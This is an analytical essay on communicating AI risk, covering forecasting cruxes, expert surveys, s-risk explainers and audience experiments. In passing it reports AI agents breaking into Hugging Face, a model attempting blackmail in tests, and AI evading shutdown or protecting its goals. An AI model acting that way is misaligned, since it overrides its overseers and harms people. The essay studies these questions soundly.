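| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
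| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about METR narrowed the disagreement most. A positive answer would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten but still leave the group medians 24 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the expected gap between a typical pair, one from each side, from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, made no difference to either median.

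Part of the reason is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think she is likely to raise her estimate much. If she thought there was a 20% chance that she would one day put the risk at 1%, her present estimate would have to be at least 0.2%, so the most she can allow is a 10% chance. The deadline matters too, since events before 2030 can resolve only some of the uncertainty about 2100.

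The sides were closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also doubted that even a powerful AI could kill everyone, and trusted society to react in time. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," but a newspaper that reported only "0.12% against 20%" would make the sceptics sound unworried.

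### Are cruxes just rationalisations?

People may hold a view because of temperament or the company they keep, and then name a respectable-sounding crux when asked. Some results fit this suspicion. For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected respected peers to change their minds only for good reasons, but they can't rule out simple conformity.

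The answers weren't very stable either. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 37% after a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents. In a longer, similar exercise, the median estimate after such incidents was only 17%, lower than the estimate if none occurred. Further thought could justify this reversal, because deadly incidents might frighten governments into acting, but people could also have been making up their conditional beliefs on the spot.

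I think the exercise still has value, because a written crux with a number attached is much easier to test than a vague one. The sceptics have said that a particular finding would raise their estimate tenfold. If METR reports that finding and they stay at 0.1%, everyone can see that it wasn't their crux. This only works if the wording is strict. The question requires an ability to evade shutdown, so the Hugging Face break-in doesn't meet the condition by itself, because OpenAI contained the agents. Without that requirement, each side could have interpreted the incident however it liked.

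Small shifts in opinion are also common in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their opponents reported whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but forecasters of extinction can't.

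Forecasting questions also leave out disagreements that no event will settle. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Whether life under kind AI rulers would be a catastrophe is partly a moral question, so it could not have appeared in the table. A writer who names a crux should also say which type it is, so readers know whether to wait for evidence or consult their own values.

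### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

The sceptics in that study had read up on AI risk, but most AI researchers haven't, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, who mostly came from the fellowship that supported his study.

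Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field found two clusters of belief, one that saw future AI as a controllable tool that its owners can switch off and another that expected it to behave more like an agent with drives of its own. Respondents who knew the safety terms better were more likely to hold the second view. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

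Field found that 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, but the 63% whom Field counts as unfamiliar include some who had. He suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

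His data are a poor test of that idea. He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the largest correlation he reports between a safety term and one of these beliefs is 0.30 in size, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. 51% expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, so many people evidently had the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

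The link could also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. A few of them can shift the figures in a small sample. In a hypothetical sample of 100 researchers, 20 know a safety term, and the share who believe that AI can always be switched off is 40% both among those 20 and among the other 80. If ten safety researchers who all know the term and reject the belief join the sample, agreement among those who know the term drops to 8 out of 30, or 27%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Agreement among the rest stays at 40%.

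To separate ignorance from self-selection, a researcher would have to choose at random who learns the material. Field did this in a reading exercise, randomly assigning people one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. He found no significant difference in how their views changed. But a passage that takes under five minutes to read can't teach someone a literature, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

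The forecasters' study is better evidence that knowledge doesn't remove scepticism, since the median sceptic's estimate was still only 0.12% after 80 hours of work. However, the institute had picked those sceptics partly for the quality of their reasoning, so they may not resemble a busy engineer who has never encountered the arguments. I think ignorance explains some scepticism among AI researchers and self-selection explains much of Field's correlation, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Sceptics could also accuse safety researchers of ignorance, because those in Field's survey knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Outreach writers who tell readers that "the doubters just haven't read the research" are claiming more than this survey can support.

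### What two rival teams agree on

Writing down what two sides agree on can be more useful than trying again to convert the other side. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November 2025, sets out the shared beliefs of the teams behind those two texts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for the AI 2027 team.

The two sides acknowledged that they still disagreed. Kokotajlo's team expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and thought this could include superintelligence and swarms of machines collecting energy around the sun. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth. They disagree mainly about whether progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research, and how quickly the results will spread beyond the laboratory.

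An AI-generated abstract of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists points of agreement that don't depend on that crux. The teams agree that AI will matter economically at least about as much as the internet, and that alignment is unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone for safety. They don't want AI to control critical systems by itself or to improve itself without anyone watching. They favour transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track what companies are doing. They also want the economy to benefit from AI.

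The abstract predicts without qualification that AI will keep failing at routine tasks until at least 2029. That is probably too strong for a joint position, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was around 2030, so he must have thought an earlier arrival quite possible.

Readers who followed only the argument about dates could easily miss how much the two teams agree on policy. A government could require audits without first deciding who is right about 2030. But the agreement doesn't extend to a halt to AI development, which MIRI wants, and neither team represents people who think talk of catastrophe is a distraction. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss why a "middle ground" between the views is hard to find and how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

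### When two sides are one too many

Presenting both sides can mislead people when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. Journalists who gave a climate scientist and a contrarian equal time made a settled question look open. Some people who warn about AI fear that naming the key points of disagreement and quoting sceptics will mislead the public in the same way. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the scepticism that delayed climate policy.

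The comparison fails on the central question, because AI experts really are split. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Leaving out the sceptics would create a false consensus. (Whether mentioning them makes a text more or less persuasive is a separate question, which experiments can answer.)

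But a two-sided text can still leave out people with intermediate views, so the adversarial collaboration would be a bad source for a newspaper graphic. The institute recruited people who said less than 1% or seemed likely to say more than 10%, so its figures of 0.12% and 20% show how far apart those two groups were, not where experts in general stand. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament said 3%, within the range the follow-up was designed to exclude.

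Writers can avoid both mistakes by deciding separately for each claim how much room to give opposing views. Even Coxon and Hubinger saw little or no risk of extinction from the models of the time, so writers don't need to include an opposing voice on that point. But a fair account of whether later systems will acquire dangerous goals of their own includes the best argument on each side and what evidence would count against it.

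## A worked example: explaining risks of vast suffering

S-risks, the risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, are harder to explain than the risk of extinction. Readers already understand death and want to avoid it. The victims of an s-risk, however, may not exist for centuries and may be computer programs, and readers may not agree that their suffering matters more than other losses. A writer therefore has to explain many premises, and may be tempted to describe something horrible instead.

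### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, the average across all possible futures, weighted by probability. They count only suffering that people or their successors might be able to influence.

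Two people can agree exactly on how bad an event would be and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because they expect different amounts of suffering in the future. Suppose one unit is all the suffering there has ever been on Earth. A pessimist thinks the future has a 99% chance of containing 100 units and a 1% chance of containing a million, so the expected amount is 99 + 10,000, or 10,099 units. A disaster that added 50 units would cause fifty times as much suffering as all of history, but that is only about 0.5% of what the pessimist already expects, so it probably wouldn't count as an s-risk. For an optimist who is sure the future will contain 100 units, the same disaster would add 50%, so it would count.

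Most introductions use a simpler definition. Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), a talk for newcomers, describes suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far", and 80,000 Hours' *‘S-risks’* does much the same. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives both definitions without noting the difference. The simpler one suits a short text because readers can understand it without knowing what an expected value is.

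An s-risk differs from extinction because it requires someone to be alive and suffering. It also differs from existential catastrophe more broadly, since either can happen without the other. Baumann gives an empty universe as an example of an existential catastrophe that isn't an s-risk. A successful civilisation that runs on suffering computer programs could be an s-risk without being an existential catastrophe, and an uncontrolled AI could cause both. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones, which they call an s-risk but not an existential risk. There would be one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, a ratio equivalent to less than one person in today's world. The victims would still outnumber everyone now alive by about a quadrillion to one.

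The distinction also affects what people should do. Daniel points out that disaster shelters could help humanity survive without making the future better for those who live in it. Conversely, a guarantee that a superintelligence would shut itself down after 1,000 years would prevent very long-lasting suffering but do little to stop the system from killing everyone first.

### A guide and a video

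The Center on Long-Term Risk published Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* in 2023. Despite its title, the guide is long and full of references. *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction* (2024) is a short animated video by the YouTube channel Rational Animations, based on a script that won the channel's writing contest.

DiGiovanni gives three premises. The first is that people should focus on the long-term future, because most beings who matter will live then and it is possible to help them. The second is that reducing intense suffering should be among the top priorities. The third is that the best way to do this is to prevent the worst outcomes rather than to remove suffering from typical futures. He notes that the third premise also assumes the worst outcomes aren't too improbable to matter.

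The video has no numbered premises, but its narrator gives four reasons to take s-risks seriously. The future population could be huge, technology gives people more power to cause suffering, suffering can happen without anyone wanting it, and people can act now to make it less likely. The guide and the video treat five main premises differently:

| Premise | Guide | Video |
|---|---|---|
| The future could contain vastly more beings than exist today | Stated as plausible | Stated, on condition that humanity or its descendants spread into space |
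| Artificial systems can suffer | Stated as controversial, but not defended | Assumed |
| Bad conditions could last indefinitely | Explained, mainly through AI | Stated in one sentence, without a mechanism |
| People today can predictably reduce the risk | Stated, with the main objection | Stated, with examples but no objection |
| Preventing extreme suffering deserves priority | Stated, with moral views that disagree | Left to the viewer's own ethics |

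DiGiovanni only refers readers to other books and papers on artificial suffering. Baumann says that several popular theories of consciousness allow for it in principle, and asks when, if ever, a person would stop being conscious if their neurons were replaced one by one with computer chips that do the same job. He admits that the debate isn't settled. Viewers of the video hear about a sentient program in terrible pain but not that philosophers disagree about whether a program could be sentient. Some s-risks don't require artificial suffering to be possible, such as the spread of wild animals to other planets, where predators and disease would make many of them suffer.

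The guide explains how bad conditions could last. An AI system judges its plans by its present goals, so it has a reason to keep those goals in its later versions. If such a system defeated its rivals and stopped people from interfering, its goals could shape the future for a very long time. This step assumes that AI systems will have lasting goals of their own, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also does, and readers who doubt that assumption can reject the step. The video's narrator says only that an s-risk may be very hard to escape once it has begun, which gives those readers no specific premise to reject.

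### Can anyone help from here?

The two differ most on the premise about influence. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that an action's distant effects depend on so many unknown things that nobody can tell whether it will do more good than harm. DiGiovanni replies that if the world could soon enter a bad state that would then last, people may only need to predict what would steer it towards a better one, rather than predict the whole future. They could also help later generations, who will know more, to deal with the problem. He concedes that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states are worse.

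He has since become more doubtful. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that there are many relevant futures nobody has thought of, so people who want to benefit everyone impartially can't compare the overall effects of their strategies. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, stresses that it applies to impartial altruism and doesn't imply that nothing people do matters. But the argument is a serious problem for a case that rests on helping beings in the far future, and people who read only the beginner's guide won't learn how seriously its author now takes this problem.

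The video's narrator first suggests "expanding our moral circle", which means getting people to care about more kinds of beings. DiGiovanni warns that this could backfire. A civilisation that values digital minds might create many more of them, some with miserable lives. A small error might also cause an AI system trained to care about those minds to harm them instead. For example, a bug once made an OpenAI language model produce the outputs that people rated worst. The narrator doesn't tell viewers about these risks.

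The guide doesn't argue that the future will be bad overall. This is consistent with the 2019 guidelines on discussing s-risks, though they may not have influenced it. One commenter on the video's script asked whether human extinction would be desirable if it prevented an s-risk. The narrator had said that extinction isn't the only alternative to vast suffering, but the question shows how easily people can conclude that it is. The guide warns that people who try to minimise suffering by simple calculation could do harm, because they can't foresee all the consequences.

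### Doubt and imagery

The guide is full of words such as "plausibly" and "might", which are honest but, like Coxon's "could", fit almost any probability. DiGiovanni is more informative in the summary, where he says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and in a footnote, where he says that nobody has made a case that s-risks are highly probable. Neither the guide nor the video gives an overall probability.

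The video's narrator admits that every example is speculative and can sound like science fiction, then points out that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs destroying cities in a 1914 novel. This shows that a strange prediction can come true, but Wells also wrote about a time machine and a Martian invasion, which have not. Daniel handles fiction better. He opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man makes a digital copy of a woman endure months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He then tells the audience that this exact story is virtually certain not to happen and that it wasn't an s-risk. Baumann (2018) is also clear about the status of his examples in *A typology of s-risks*, where he calls them informed guesses.

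The video describes galaxies at war under tyrants, factory farms on countless planets, and a program trapped in agony and copied onto billions of computers. These images help people see that vast suffering could come from cruelty, indifference or accident. But they also make the three cases look equally well founded, even though we know that people suffer in wars and the program's suffering depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

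The narrator says that such scenarios can be worrying together even if each is unlikely. That is true up to a point, but the scenarios, like AI Impacts' ten arguments, may not be independent. If they all required people or machines to settle space, and the chance of that were only 3%, their combined probability couldn't be more than 3%, however many there were.

The narrator's comparison with seat belts is also weaker than it looks. The narrator says that people wear them although the yearly risk of dying in a car accident is only about 1 in 10,000. That figure comes from counting deaths, and engineers have tested seat belts. Nobody has counted s-risks or tested a remedy, so the comparison relies on the premise that people can do something useful about s-risks.

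The video also borrows a lottery comparison from Althaus and Gloor, in which preventing extinction is like buying more tickets for possible futures, and preventing s-risks is like improving the tickets. More tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the lowest ratio a person would accept. If the future is expected to contain ten times as much happiness as suffering, someone who would accept five to one would want more tickets, but someone who demands twenty to one would not. The narrator says that more tickets aren't worth buying if the bad outweighs the good in the average future, but doesn't mention what Althaus and Gloor expect. They think expected happiness is greater than expected suffering if the two count equally, but mostly because of a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of happiness, and they are less confident that the median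 future would be good.

### One paragraph, written three ways

This constructed paragraph is typical of alarming outreach:

> Extinction isn't the worst thing AI could do. Soon it could fill the galaxy with trillions of digital minds in endless agony, unable to scream and unable to die. Ours may be the last generation that can stop this. Nothing matters more.

It assumes that programs can suffer, that their suffering would be permanent, and that people today can prevent it. It also concludes that this matters most because it would be the worst outcome. Daniel sets out that argument to reject it, because it ignores how likely the risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying.

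The same writer could state the case in about 60 words (the percentages here and in the longer version are invented):

> If people settle space and computer programs can suffer, the future could contain far more suffering than all of history. I'd guess there's a 1% chance that all of this will happen. I'd still work on preventing it first, because I think extreme suffering matters more than lost happiness. The best objection is that nobody knows which actions now would help.

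With about 180 words, there is room to explain more:

> Suppose people or AI systems settle other planets and run enormous numbers of computer programs. If some of those programs can suffer, and whoever is in charge doesn't care, the future could contain far more suffering than all of history. It might be impossible to stop, because a powerful AI system would have reason to protect its goals from later changes. I'd guess there's about a 1% chance of this within a thousand years, but someone could persuade me it's as high as 10% or as low as 0.01%. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can suffer, and if I became convinced that none can, I'd drop this worry. I'd still prioritize it over preventing extinction, because I think extreme suffering matters far more than missed happiness. Many thoughtful people disagree with that. The strongest objection is that nobody can tell what today's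 actions will do to such a distant future, so trying to help could make things worse. I think research on stopping AI systems from threatening each other is a fairly safe choice, but I can't show that it will work.

The 60-word version leaves out the reason the suffering might last, the role of AI, the date and the range around the 1%. The first omission matters most, because without that reason readers can't see why anyone should act now instead of leaving the problem to people who will understand it better. The version also mentions influence only in the objection, so someone could accept every sentence and still have no reason to think that work done today would help.

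No evidence could disprove the original paragraph, because it only describes what AI "could" do and what "may" be true of this generation. Readers of the short version can tell that the feared future won't happen if people stay on Earth or if programs can't suffer. But its 1% has no date, so nobody could ever score it. The longer version gives a date, though no reader will live to see it, and identifies the discovery that would change the writer's mind. Readers can also work out that the danger would be less lasting if powerful AI systems don't protect their goals. But there is no agreed test for whether a program suffers, so readers may never find out whether the claim is true.

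No discovery could settle the value premise, but readers can test whether they accept it. The video's narrator asks viewers to imagine a universe with many happy galaxies and one galaxy full of people in extreme suffering. Almost everyone would want to free those people, which shows that their suffering matters but not that it matters more than everything else. A harder question is whether it would be better for none of the galaxies to exist, if that were the only way to spare those people. Someone who says no can still want to prevent s-risks, but has a reason to put preventing extinction first.

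## What experiments show about audiences

No experiment has compared how readers respond to those three versions of the s-risk paragraph. Researchers have tested other texts and talks about AI risk, but they measured different things.

Suppose a council sends a leaflet about flooding to every house on a street. One man now thinks a flood is more likely, so the leaflet has changed his belief. His neighbour already thought it was that likely, but now she lies awake when it rains, so the leaflet has changed her concern. A third resident orders sandbags, so it has changed that person's actions. None of these changes shows that anyone understood why the river floods. The council would have to ask the residents to find that out.

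The six studies described here each measured people's responses in a single session, so they can't show whether any effect lasts. The responses also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people may respond differently now.

### The same question, before and after

The simplest method is to ask people a question, give them something to read or watch, and ask again. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory did this with 500 American and Dutch adults, using news articles and videos. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. She also asked them to rank events that could cause extinction, and about 40% mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list. She counted people who moved it down as showing no effect, so random changes of mind would also have produced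 a positive result.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same method at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and the analysis covers the 89 whose answers before and after the event could be matched.

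The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with seven ranges to choose from. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% after it. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
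| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.) This makes sense if the others already knew the arguments. But the last row's 20% is only two people, who called themselves experts. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

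Kestin and Soares calculate that the overall pattern is 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as it is if they were equally likely to move up or down. That practically rules out luck, but not social pressure. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The study also had no comparison group to show how much answers change when people simply think about the question twice. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book the talk was based on, so an independent team should repeat the study.

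The ranges also make the size of the changes hard to judge. A move from 59% to 61% crosses into the next range and counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% stays within one range and counts as no change.

The audience's figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll with the same wording. Respondents at Harvard were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", an assumption the researchers' survey didn't include. Maya, the imaginary researcher who put the risk at 10% overall but 22% without strict controls, would have given the higher figure in the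 Harvard survey.

People also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had previously heard only a little about the topic. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, and it may be. But specialists have argued about this question for years, so a newcomer who understood both the case and the counterarguments could reasonably have become less sure.

### An argument about music

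*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls from 2024 in which AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments came from the group's list of reasons to worry about AI. As a check, the eleventh was also introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

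Readers rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. Some may have meant only that they believed its claim about music, which is reasonable. If so, a high rating doesn't show that a reader thinks an argument supports its conclusion. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their probability of doom from 26% to zero.

The probabilities people gave are more informative, but they hardly changed. In the main round, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their answer, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by little more than one percentage point. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

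The arguments that raised probabilities most were about human affairs getting out of control, such as through dangerous new tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as capable agents with bad goals came next. But only about 45 people read each argument, so a few of them could have changed the order.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. One reader of the results noticed that this argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. The median participant's estimate was 11%, so for many people, lowering their estimate was a sensible response to learning that experts were less worried than they were.

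The first round had only 40 people, but its results were more striking. Participants saw counterarguments under each argument, as readers of the AI Impacts list do. Twenty-one people lowered their probability, seven raised it and twelve left it unchanged. If the 28 people who changed their answers had each been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in eighty times. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, answers rose slightly overall. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the earlier fall.

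That is probably right, but the evidence is a comparison between separate rounds. A proper test would randomly assign people to read the argument alone, the argument with an objection, or the argument with an objection and a reply. The third group matters because people in the poll read the objections last. They might have lowered their answers because the objections convinced them or because they tend to side with whatever they read last, and the poll can't distinguish between these explanations. If a good objection convinced them, their lower answer was the better-informed one.

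The answer format also affected people's answers. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made low answers look normal. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to stop a slider at the same place twice, so some of the changes were accidental. At Harvard, the lowest option was "under 5%" and three of the seven options were above 60%, which may have encouraged high estimates if people treat the options as a guide to what is normal.

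### Human-like words and frightening facts

Writers often say that an AI system "thinks", "wants" or "decides", and critics worry that such words make readers imagine a mind. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Americans who had no background in computer science. They recruited 900 people and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

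Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation. Two read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two read about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. For each subject, one group's text described the technology in human terms, and the other's gave the same content without them. The human-like text on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers assigned people to groups at random so they could compare how much views changed with each wording.

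The researchers used 13 measures of belief and concern, covering who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. For each measure they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both subjects combined, the data favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

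For language models alone, however, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The human-like phrases were also fairly mild and appeared in neutral articles. A sentence such as "the AI wants to escape" in a text about extinction might have more effect, as might years of reading such phrases. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that replacing "thinks" with "processes" in one article will change readers' beliefs about AI, though writers may still prefer the accurate word.

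The fifth group, 97 people after exclusions, read about severe dangers from AI. Their packet combined extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report on tests in which an AI model tried blackmail. Afterwards they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factors for these two changes were about 147,000 and 37, meaning the data were that many times as likely if the average answer had changed as if it hadn't.

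The inconclusive result for loss of control is surprising, because the packet described AI systems drifting from their goals and seeking power. This may be because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later statements were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a rise in worry. The questions about safety testing also changed, so that result is less certain than it looks. Everyone faced the same change of questions, so comparing the danger group with the people who read neutral articles would have helped account for it. But the main test compared only the danger group's answers before and after the reading.

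After reading about the dangers, people also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and elsewhere the paper calls a slightly larger factor weak.

### What people would act on

Campaigners also want to know which warnings would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) put this question to 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 short messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 screens of four messages and picked the best and worst on each screen. Jobs ranked first among the themes, messages about children also did well, and existential risk ranked last.

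This forced-choice method, known as MaxDiff, stops people from giving everything top marks, but it also discards information about how strongly they feel. Suppose Rosa sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction. She believes all four and would sign a petition about any of them, but she cares most about children and least about extinction. Tom believes none of them and would sign nothing. He still has to choose, so he picks children as the least implausible and extinction as the most. Their answers are identical, so no analysis of them could show that only Rosa believes in the risk of extinction.

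So last place means that other messages beat the ones about extinction. Many people evidently do take the danger seriously, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more, which someone can believe while still thinking AI might kill everyone. Many in this group named climate change.

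It is also unclear how well the method measured willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they also describe participants as choosing the most and least "compelling" messages. As the music argument shows, we may learn little from that word. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to anyone. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

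Because each theme had three messages, one bad message can also greatly lower a theme's result. The mental health theme did worse because of a message about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real. Without that message, people chose the theme as best about as often as worst. The extinction messages might also have done better with different wording, although the theme ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

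The paper attributes the low score partly to people's reluctance to think about their own death and their difficulty in relating to something so far outside their experience. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for either in the case of AI. The test shows which messages people chose but not why, and they may have had ordinary reasons, such as concern about paying a mortgage.

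### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Some critics fear that talk of extinction is so persuasive that it makes people forget the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

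Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. These ratings measure belief and, less directly, concern.

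The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. An effect is usually considered reliable if its p-value is below 0.05, but about three of the 69 tests would meet that standard by chance even if the headlines had no effect on anything. The p-values in this table are therefore adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
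|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

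Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 1,800 more participants. Based on the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect in that experiment was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction was small.

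Participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an event that ends humanity must have more impact than biased software. They may not have taken the existential outcomes literally, or may have rated both near the top of the scale. In some of the experiments, the researchers also invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Signatures would be a rare measure of action, but the article doesn't report how many people signed.

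This is the best experiment of the six because it was large, used random assignment and repeated its main test, but it answers a narrower question than its title suggests. A reader can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose which risks to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Researchers would have to study budgets and agendas, rather than readers, to find out.

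Another version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction causes hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. A survey of individuals can't test that either.

### Can readers find the premises?

Someone who understands an argument can say what it depends on. No published experiment appears to test whether ordinary readers can identify the premises of an argument about AI risk. Existing studies measure whether a text changes people's answers, but a reader can raise her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20% without being able to say which claim persuaded her.

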